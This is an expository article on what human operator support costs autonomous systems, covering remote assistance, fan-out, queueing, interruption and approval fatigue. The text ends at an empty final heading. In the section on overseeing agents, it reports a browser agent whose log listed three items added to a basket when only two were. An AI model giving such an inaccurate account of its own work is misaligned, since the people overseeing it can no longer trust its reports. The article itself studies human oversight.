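# The Cost of Human Operator Support for Autonomous Systems

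## Why autonomous systems call on people, and what a planner does

An autonomous system is a machine or program that picks its own actions for long stretches without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, pavement delivery robots, planetary rovers and software agents, which are programs that carry out jobs such as looking after a company's servers. Almost all of them sometimes need an operator, a person who answers questions, advises or takes over while the system works, usually from a distance. The task stands still while the system waits for help, an employer pays the operator's wages, and the operator has to interrupt other work. Engineers consider these costs when they decide how many operators to keep on duty and when they write the rule that determines whether a system calls one.

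In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe the vast majority of autonomous systems under development as semi-autonomous. Such systems work alone under some conditions and need a person's help in others, because they plan with approximate models of their surroundings that don't cover every situation. A rover whose wheel meets unexpected resistance may stop and wait for a new plan from the command centre. A car that can no longer detect the lane markings may return control to its driver.

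*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a driverless taxi has no driver to take over. Engineers design an automated driving system for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain, and a trip can go outside those conditions halfway down a street. Someone then has to help the vehicle remotely.

Companies disclose little about how often their autonomous systems need human help. In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on information from seven driverless-vehicle companies in the United States. All seven rely on remote staff when a vehicle cannot proceed or its driving system is unsure how to, but none would say how often. Markey's office takes this silence as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are, but that inference is speculative.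 Without the rate of requests, nobody outside the companies can work out what the support costs per trip.

### Four kinds of support

Writers in the field do not agree on terms. Shi and colleagues note that one United Nations document uses "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance, while a 2022 survey uses it for everything except driving. For counting costs, four kinds of support are worth separating: continuous monitoring, remote assistance, remote driving and physical rescue.

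In continuous monitoring, the operator watches for trouble in the data the system sends back, such as camera images, position and machine status. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists this as a separate kind of support, in which the operator has very limited means of intervening. Shi and colleagues include it in the other kinds of remote support, arguing that a person can monitor well only with a defined purpose, knowing what to look for and what to do about it. That is a sensible way to define monitoring, but a cost estimate should still list it separately, because it takes up a person's hours even on days when nothing goes wrong.

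In remote assistance, the operator supplies information or advice and the system keeps control. The engineering standard SAE J3016 calls it "event-driven", meaning it happens when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives a typical case: a car reaches a building site with an odd arrangement of cones and sends a request to confirm which lane they close. The car's software can reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the staff who answer do not watch the cars continuously.

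In remote driving, the operator does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. Few of the companies in the Senate inquiry acknowledge doing this. Tesla told Markey's office that its operators can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting a vehicle from driving it by where the operator's input enters. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and then acts on the controls. The operator is assisting if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. An operator with a steering wheel may therefore be doing either. Suppose the car has stopped for a dark patch that might be an object or only a shadow. The operator could steer over it on a simulator-like console, and the car could treat that movement merely as the answer "shadow" and then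 drive itself.

The distinction matters for cost because a remote driver must watch the whole time, while an assistant can often approve a manoeuvre and turn to something else. But if the assistant's advice takes the car outside the conditions its designers planned for, such as an instruction to ignore an object it has detected, the car can no longer be relied on to avoid a collision. Shi and colleagues then require the assistant to monitor the car continuously, so a short answer can lead to a longer job.

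When no message will help a robot, someone has to rescue it in person. *Attune* (2026), a study of how robot operators direct their attention, notes that people often have to help robots by hand, for example by clearing obstacles. In March 2026 a Waymo taxi stopped sideways across a road in Austin, Texas, in the middle of a U-turn, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach the company, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a garage. The episode lasted under three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. The officer was not on Waymo's payroll, so a tally of the company's own spending would miss the officer's time.

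Remote help of either sort can begin when the system requests it, even if nobody is watching. It can also begin with an intervention, in which an operator who is already watching notices a problem and steps in unasked.

### Planner, objective, policy

Whether to send a request is a choice among actions, and in many robots a planner makes it. The planner is the part of the system that chooses actions by comparing their expected results. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S the world can be in, a set of actions A, a table T of probabilities that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count:

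⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state:

π : S → A

The objective is the quantity the planner tries to make as large, or as small, as it can. Here it is the total discounted reward that a policy earns on average from its starting point, where E stands for the average over everything chance might do and t counts the steps:

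V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The planner's job is then to find, exactly or nearly, the best policy:

π* = argmax V(π)

Some models use costs in place of rewards and look for the smallest total. Nothing changes but the sign.

Robots seldom know the state they are in. Sensors are noisy, and a camera may not show whether a gap is wide enough. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, allows for this. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, set it out with three further parts: a set Ω of possible observations, a table O of how likely each observation is in each state, and a starting belief b₀, which is a probability for every state:

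⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀⟩

Because the true state is hidden, the policy assigns actions to beliefs instead of states. The planner updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation.

Lauri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard toy problem in which an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure's door and −100 for opening the tiger's. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. At even odds, opening a door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average. After the agent listens once, the likelier door has the treasure behind it with probability 0.85, and opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still a loss. If listening again gives the same result, the probability rises to about 0.97 and opening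 the door is worth about 6.7. Listening is worthwhile, even though it moves the agent no closer to the treasure, because it changes which door the agent opens, or whether it opens one yet.

A request to an operator likewise gains information at a cost, but here a person does the listening, and a planner accounts for that person's effort only if the designer includes it in the objective. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman, Williams and colleagues, 2020) points out that a plan's cost is traditionally the sum of the costs of all its actions, whoever performs them. If cost is measured in minutes, ten minutes of a person's work counts the same as ten minutes of a robot's. The designer can choose another measure. The paper's example, for a parcel service with a partly automated van, is the mileage the human has to drive.

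Basich and colleagues go further and have the planner choose a level of human involvement along with each action. A person may carry out the action, approve it beforehand, stand ready to override it, or not be involved. Each level has a human cost, and the planner looks for the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost, including the cost of human help.

### Three resources, two ways of spending them

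*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a software agent as continually deciding how much computation, information, money, risk and human attention to use in working out what to do. For operator support, the resources that matter most are time, money and attention. Each has a per-request cost, which is the amount one request consumes, and a standby cost, which is the amount needed to keep operators available whether or not any request arrives.

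| Resource | Per request | Standby |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The task waits while an operator picks up the request, studies the scene and replies | Operators spend hours on shift between requests and cannot take on other work |
| Money | The employer pays for the minutes the request takes, or for sending out a crew | The employer pays for wages, workstations and data links through the whole shift |
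| Attention | The operator breaks off other work and has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene | The operator keeps watch for trouble that seldom comes |

The cells overlap, so adding them up can be misleading. An operator's minute appears under time and, as wages, under money, so a designer who includes both in the objective counts it twice. The delay to the task is a separate loss from the operator's time, even when the same clock measures both.

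The two columns also matter to different decisions. By the time a robot gets stuck, the company has already committed to paying for the shift, and one more request will not change that bill. A planner weighing a single request therefore has reason to look only at the first column. Over a year, however, the two columns are linked, because a fleet that sends many requests needs more people on duty. Of the four kinds of support, monitoring falls almost entirely under standby. Remote assistance falls under both columns, so figures for "the cost of a request" can differ greatly depending on how much of the shift's cost they include.

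### A robot at an obstruction

Here is an invented example, with invented numbers. A delivery robot is carrying a meal along a pavement when it meets an obstruction. Builders have left a barrier across most of the path, and the robot's sensors cannot settle whether the remaining gap is wide enough. It has three possible actions:

- Push on. This works with probability 0.9 and earns $5. If it fails, the robot jams, somebody has to come out and free it, and the failure costs $40.
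- Turn back. The robot gives up the delivery, for a value of 0.
- Ask. An operator looks at the camera picture and says whether the robot will fit, and the robot then pushes on or turns back.

In POMDP terms, the hidden state is either "wide enough" or "too narrow", the starting belief gives "wide enough" a probability of 0.9, and asking corresponds to listening in the tiger problem. The example doesn't specify the cost of a request or the reliability of the answer. Operators do make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

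A planner's design implies a cost for asking a person for help, even if the designer never considered one. If the planner can send requests and its objective doesn't penalize them, the cost is zero. If the planner can't send requests, the cost is effectively infinite.

If the planner assigns no penalty to asking, and the operator's answers are useful, asking never scores worse than guessing. The robot would ask for help at a gap it had a 99.9 per cent chance of clearing as readily as at this one, and a fleet following the same rule would keep its operators busy with trivial questions when a hard one came in. Each request still takes up operators' time, but the planner doesn't count it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, describes a similar problem in shops and restaurants. Staff had to acknowledge arrival alerts, enter preparation times, load the food and confirm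 deliveries in a separate app, and one worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up. These workers were not operators, but the robots' apparent independence depended partly on their time.

Ruling out help is no better, because the robot must then choose between continuing and turning back even when a person could make the decision at a glance. Nor does it eliminate all human labour, since someone still has to walk out and free the robot when it jams. According to Foster, rules for calling on a person must weigh the delay and the drain on attention against the risk that a system acting alone will make an irreversible error.

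## Time: delay to the task, and how many robots one person can supervise

When a robot needs help, its task is delayed while someone notices the problem and a message reaches an operator, who may be busy with another robot. The operator then has to understand the scene, choose a response and send it back, which adds to the delay. Some of these steps also use the operator's own time, which limits how many robots one person can supervise.

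### From the request to the answer

The delay can begin well before the robot requests help. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. If it measures its progress by its distance from the target, it won't request help until it gets stuck. An operator watching a map might intervene sooner.

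Once the robot sends a request, the message has to cross a network. Senator Markey's inquiry asked driverless-vehicle companies how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a person begins to help, and from that person's input until the vehicle acts on it. Most of the figures that came back were for something narrower: the signal delay, or latency, which is the time a message takes to travel one way. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these:

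| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the United States | 150 | not published |
| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 | not published |
| Nuro | 200 | not published |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | none given | none given |

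Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave no times. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

When the message arrives, Olsen and Goodrich say, the operator still has to do four things: choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do, and put the plan into a form the robot accepts. Software can choose the robot, but a poor rule wastes the operator's time. If it always picks the robot that has made the least progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even though it may be best to abandon it. Understanding the situation is slow because a robot's front camera shows only what lies ahead, so an operator who has just switched to that robot must remember, or search for, what is beside and behind it. Olsen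 and Goodrich think this step probably limits how many robots a person can handle more than any other, however capable the robots are.

The operator takes much longer to look and respond than the signal takes to travel. In its letter to the senator, Waymo put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", including the signal's trip both ways and the operator's time. If the signal is equally fast in both directions, the round trip takes about 0.3 seconds for Waymo's American operators and 0.5 seconds for those abroad. If the whole exchange took five seconds, the signal would account for 6 to 10 per cent of it.

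Signal delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because the operator steers using delayed video. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. At 10 miles per hour, Tesla's limit for remote operators, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

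The time an operator takes to answer can also differ from the time the task is delayed. According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an operator answers. Such a request may not delay the passenger, though an operator may already have started to look at it. Waymo gave no figures for how often its cars stand waiting or how long the slowest answers take.

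### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich use two measures to work out how many robots one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again.

The delay to the task and the number of robots one person can supervise both depend on what level of performance is acceptable. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot following a list of waypoints could still be expected to work at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while a robot that needed a new instruction at each junction had dropped to almost nothing. The waypoint robot's neglect time, which is how long it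 can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, is therefore longer than 30 seconds if the designer accepts 30 per cent of capacity, but shorter if the designer requires 50 per cent.

Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of an operator's time (both numbers are invented). Over each 10-minute cycle it takes up a tenth of the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this fraction robot attention demand. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, it is:

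attention demand = IT / (IT + NT) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

If all the robots are alike and work independently, N of them take up N times this fraction, and the total can't exceed 1. The largest team one operator can supervise, the fan-out, is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 9 / 1 + 1 = 10

While one robot works alone for 9 minutes, the operator has time to help nine others for one minute each. The "+ 1" is for the robot working alone.

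Either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise the fan-out to 19. But a change that improves one of these times can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can reason for itself if the operator describes its surroundings and task in formal logic. The robot would run longer on its own, but writing the description could take so long that attention demand would rise.

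A designer can also raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this doesn't help when the aim is to reach a target quickly. In the delivery example, halving the speed would double the neglect time and raise the fan-out from 10 to 19. At any moment one robot would be getting help and 18 would be moving at half speed, which covers the same ground as nine moving at full speed, so the company would gain nothing from the nine extra robots. Slowing down might be useful if the robot did its work along the way, for example by examining the rocks and trees it passed.

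In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood measured the effect of speed in races where people used simulated robots to search mazes. They gave each person more robots than anyone could keep busy, and took the average number in motion as the fan-out. They tested robots that stopped at the first obstacle, and tripling the speed of these cut the fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89. The ground covered, estimated roughly by multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed, stayed about the same. With robots that could bounce off obstacles, a fivefold increase in speed cut the fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62 but raised the ground covered by about 80 per cent, so choosing robots by fan-out alone would have favoured the slowest ones even though faster ones covered more ground.

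In the same races, fan-out varied with the surroundings and the operator's screen. Robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 9.09 in mazes where obstacles filled 22 per cent of the space, and 5.11 where they filled 35 per cent. When Olsen and Wood repeated the 35 per cent mazes with a lower-resolution display, which made people scroll, fan-out fell to 3.97.

### Queues and unnoticed problems

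A fan-out of 10 leaves the delivery operator no slack. Each robot would have to need help at the very moment the operator finished with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle's wait time is the time it spends queuing while the operator deals with another one, plus the time it goes without help because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs any. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the unnoticed problems to a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator no longer correctly understands what is happening and what will happen next. If each delivery robot spent half a minute in the queue and a minute and a half unnoticed, the fan-out would fall from 10 to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

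To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. Nine of the 12 were serving or trainee officers, but none had operated such aircraft in the field. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

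- **Manual:** a text table listed the aircraft's schedules and the next action due.
- **Passive:** the software showed the schedules as coloured timelines.
- **Active:** the software also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread the work.
- **Management by exception:** the software used the timelines but armed and fired the weapons itself, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

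On average, an aircraft waited 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, 35.0 seconds when it had to queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed it needed help. The proportions are more useful than the seconds, which would not carry over to a real mission because the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

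When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the estimated number of aircraft one person could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. The drop was smallest under management by exception, but even there operators sometimes failed to notice that an aircraft needed a new plan. Operators with the active display became so absorbed in the software's suggestions for avoiding later busy periods that they lost track of aircraft that needed help at the time.

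The experiment had only three people at each level of automation, too few to rank the levels reliably. The number of changes to the plan had a statistically significant effect on how long problems went unnoticed, but the level of automation did not. The measure of unnoticed time is also rough, because the software counted a problem as unnoticed if an aircraft needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, which could have included time spent thinking without touching the mouse.

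The result also applies less directly to systems that request help themselves. In the experiment, operators often had to notice problems on their own, such as an aircraft circling because the operator had forgotten to fire its weapon. A driverless car that requests help should avoid much of the wait for an operator to notice a problem, as long as the car detects that it needs help.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the formulas against measured team performance. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes. The number of objects they collected stopped rising at six robots, but teams of six or eight had more robots left in the maze when time ran out than smaller teams did. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

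Crandall and Cummings measured the inputs to the formula without wait time using robot teams of different sizes, and the larger the team, the higher the fan-out the formula predicted. With two robots, people had time to keep changing the robots' routes, which shortened each neglect period, whereas with eight they more often left a robot alone until it reached its goal. Neglect time thus depended on how busy the operator was as well as on what the robot could do.

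Adding wait time made the predictions more consistent, but they came out too low, possibly because the corrected formula treats a robot's time in the queue as using up the operator's time, although the operator is helping another robot. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not an exact forecast. Both versions are better suited to comparing two designs under the same conditions than to deciding how many robots to assign to a person.

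### Average load and the longest wait

Even an operator who is free much of the time may not reach a robot soon enough. Crandall and colleagues give a test for teams in which the robots differ, which is that each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose three robots each need 1 minute of help at a time, but two can work alone for 9 minutes and the third for only 1.5 minutes. Their attention demands are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to only 60 per cent of the operator's time. But if the first two need help just as the third starts working alone, the operator will be busy for 2 minutes, and the third robot's performance will fall below an acceptable level before the operator can return to it.

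The same caution applies to a recent estimate for robots that are learning new skills. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, trained a robot arm on four tasks, such as placing a disk over an upright rod. After each attempt the arm tries to undo the task so that it can start again. If it fails, it pauses and an operator restores the scene. Qiao and colleagues recorded how long one robot ran on each task and how much of the operator's time it needed, then estimated the load on a person looking after N such robots at once:

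utilisation = N × operator time per robot / running time per robot

For ten robots, the results were:

| Task | Running time, one robot | Operator time, one robot | Operator's utilisation, ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |

By the same arithmetic, one person working without a break could supervise 32 robots on the test-tube task, or 117 on the disk task. But nobody ran ten robots together, and the operator times come from a single robot, so they leave out the time a person would need to choose between several robots and take in each new scene.

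Qiao and colleagues also say that these averages do not put an upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long one might wait. Suppose all ten test-tube robots failed together and each needed its 42 seconds of help in one go. The last robot would wait 9 × 42 = 378 seconds, more than six minutes, but the formula would still give a utilisation of 30.8 per cent. The wait depends on how closely the failures bunch, which queueing theory deals with but an average over the whole run leaves out. Qiao and colleagues propose staggering the robots' work and queueing any remaining alerts, so that only the robot awaiting help has to pause. They have not yet measured how much time this would save.

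## Attention: interruption, workload and vigilance

Two requests can each take an operator thirty seconds but demand very different amounts of attention. One may need only a yes or no from an idle operator. The other may interrupt an operator who is halfway through guiding another robot and who then needs a further minute to resume that work. A timesheet would record thirty seconds for each and omit the demand on attention, which is the request's effect on the operator's other work and on the care the operator can give to later requests.

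### Getting back to work

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports an experiment in which 36 students programmed a simulated video recorder on a computer and were repeatedly interrupted for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The interruptions were the same lengths for all three groups, but one group saw a blank screen, another did a tracking task with the mouse, and the third listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The resumption lag, the time people took to make their next move on the recorder, averaged 1.32 seconds after the blank screen, 1.61 after the tracking task and 1.79 after the letter task. The letter group also took a wrong step on about 6 per cent of returns, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in the other groups.

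Monk and colleagues' explanation is that people keep their place in a task by rehearsing it, which a demanding interruption prevents. If the same is true of operators, a request that makes them study an unfamiliar scene will disrupt their original task more than an equally long request they can answer almost without thinking.

In another of their experiments, the lag rose steeply over the first 15 to 25 seconds of interruption and then began to level off. For interruptions of up to about a minute, with x for the length in seconds, the curve that fitted best was:

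resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(x)

By this formula, an operator takes about 1.8 seconds to resume a task after a 50-second interruption, but about 13 seconds in total after ten separate 5-second interruptions. Grouping small questions therefore saves attention, though the robots that asked first have to wait.

Office workers take far longer to return to interrupted work. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computers of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After answering an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and other programs before returning to any of the windows they had left. Those who had answered the alert at once then took another sixteen and a half minutes on average to settle back into the earlier work, defined as spending more than 15 seconds in the program they had left.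 For instant messages, the two averages were 8 and 11 minutes.

These averages are a poor guide to how much time a single alert takes up. The sixteen-and-a-half-minute average had a standard deviation of more than 27 minutes, and the totals include other email, browsing and anything else people chose to do before going back. In the laboratory, the computer returned people to their task immediately. A control-room operator whose next robot is already on the screen is probably closer to that case, while a programmer who stops work to answer a software agent is closer to the office workers. The office study also suggests that keeping the task's window visible would be an easy way to shorten the delay, because people returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to those that other windows had covered.

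Interruptions don't always slow the work they break into. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager who has come back from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During one set nobody disturbed them. During the other two a "supervisor" broke in about every two minutes, by telephone or instant message. In one of these sets the questions were about personnel matters, and in the other they were about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The averages below leave out the time people spent on the interruptions themselves:

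| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the interrupted sets of emails about 10 per cent faster, with no more errors, but under more stress. Mark and colleagues think they sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. Part of the gain came from writing shorter emails. The researchers did not time the moments just after each interruption, so people may have restarted slowly even though they finished sooner overall. Each set lasted only about 20 minutes, so the researchers also could not tell whether people would get used to the strain or it would build up.

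If a designer priced requests only by the minutes they take away from other work, leaving out the time spent answering, the price on these figures would be negative. The harm shows up instead in the stress ratings, which a planner can't add to a dollar total without some way to convert them.

### What people would pay not to be disturbed

Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), got a rate of exchange by asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption. Their software recorded what an office worker was doing: which program was in use, whether the person was typing or switching between windows, what was in the calendar, whether anyone was talking nearby and whether the person was facing the screen. A camera filmed over the worker's shoulder. Afterwards the worker watched the film, marked each stretch of time as a high, medium or low cost of interruption,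 and put a dollar value on each level for each kind of interruption, such as a telephone call or an alert on the screen. From these labels the software learned to estimate, from current activity alone, how likely each level was. The expected cost of an interruption is then:

expected cost = Σ (probability of each level, given current activity) × (dollar cost at that level)

In an invented example, a worker would pay $4 to avoid a call at the high level, $1 at the medium level and 10 cents at the low level. If the software estimates the probabilities of these levels as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected cost of a call now is 0.2 × $4 + 0.3 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.15. The software also forecast when the person would next be at the low level, which gave a system some basis for delaying a question that could wait.

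The software picked the right level 73 per cent of the time for one person and 64 per cent for another. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53 and 37 per cent of the time. The results may overstate the software's accuracy, because Horvitz and Apacible cut five hours of each person's activity into two-second slices and chose the test slices at random. Many test slices therefore came immediately before or after nearly identical training slices. When they tried each person's model on the other person, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, worse than guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people, including these two, reached 55 and 66 per cent.

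Instead of film, the later *BusyBody* system (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) used a small panel that popped up on the screen from time to time for users to report whether they were busy. The resulting models for four users were right 70 to 87 per cent of the time. One user put the cost of an interruption at $1 when busy and nothing when free, so a 30 per cent chance of being busy gave an expected cost of 30 cents. Collecting these reports meant interrupting the users, who found the panel somewhat annoying.

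The method would be quite easy to apply to operators, since a control room already records which robot each person is helping and for how long. The dollar values are harder to transfer because they express what an office worker would pay to avoid interruptions, whereas the employer may care more about a robot standing idle while its operator answers someone else's question.

### Too busy and not busy enough

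Interruptions also add up over a shift. By a common rule of thumb, operators work best when requests take up 40 to 70 per cent of their time. Saephan and Sadler repeat this rule in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (2025) for pilots who each look after several aircraft from the ground. They take the lower limit from Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 work on supervising autonomous vehicles, and the upper limit from Rouse's 1980 book and Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload.

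Part of the trouble at the upper end is arithmetic. If requests come at random to a single operator and the time each one takes varies in the standard way that queueing models assume, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is:

average wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × average time to deal with one request

For requests that take 14 seconds each, the wait is about 9 seconds at 40 per cent utilisation, 33 seconds at 70 per cent and just over two minutes at 90 per cent. The wait grows increasingly fast as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. The right limit on utilisation depends on how long a robot can wait and how well a person copes with hardly any pause between tasks.

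Saephan and Sadler simulated one pilot making the radio calls for a fleet of air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco, using call times from an earlier experiment with 12 licensed pilots. The calls took up 28 per cent of the pilot's time with 4 aircraft, 42 per cent with 6, 68 per cent with 10 and 80 per cent with 12. By the rule of thumb, a pilot should have between 6 and 10 aircraft. But the simulation assumed that the pilot switched between calls instantly, which Saephan and Sadler call unrealistic. If each switch took 2 seconds, 10 aircraft would take up about 77 per cent of the pilot's time, which is over the limit.

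An average also doesn't show how long a pilot works without a break. In one simulated half-hour with 12 aircraft, the pilot made calls for eleven and a half minutes without stopping. In a run with 4 aircraft, the longest such stretch was 59 seconds.

The real pilots in the earlier experiment rated their workload close to the top of the scale with 12 aircraft, which agrees with the upper limit. But errors such as using the wrong call sign were also common with 4 aircraft. The pilots may have had too little to do, or radio calls may simply be easy to get wrong.

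*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) provides better evidence that too little work does harm. In its experiment, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated driverless vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. Their only job was to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. They did this best with five to seven vehicles, and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micro-manage, misjudged which vehicles needed help and handed some over unnecessarily, which can make extra work for the remote operator.

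This supports the idea of a band but not the particular figures, because the experiment counted vehicles rather than the share of time people were busy. Saephan and Sadler say it is unclear whether the old limits apply to pilots with several aircraft, and that the best range may differ between jobs. Seventy per cent is a reasonable first guess for a staffing plan. There is less evidence for the 40 per cent limit, and I would not expect an operator's performance to decline just because utilisation fell to 35 per cent on a quiet afternoon.

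### Watching and approving

Many software agents ask permission before taking certain steps, and the person approving them needs vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. Users have little day-to-day reason to read closely when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, a person who approves them all unread saves time on every prompt, is right 199 times out of 200, and sees no sign of a problem in an ordinary day's work.

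Mitchell and colleagues add two older findings from research on automation. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Also, the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Their position paper brings together other people's evidence and does not measure how quickly attention fades.

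A high approval rate would not settle the matter either, because an agent that is nearly always right should have nearly everything approved. The number of errors that get past the person is a more useful measure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this with an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each ran three jobs at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of every step. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts that finished gave a wrong result. In one, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the basket, although the basket held only two.

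The researchers then designed a clearer display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

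These results are rough because each study had 12 people, and sessions of about an hour can't show what happens after months of approving prompts. The studies do show that people miss errors even when they are fresh and know that checking is the task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who supervise agents, training them to notice their own fatigue, and adding pauses that make them think, all of which take staff time. Prompting people less often might also help, since a prompt they approve without reading interrupts them and gives the agent no useful information.

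### A price that changes with the operator

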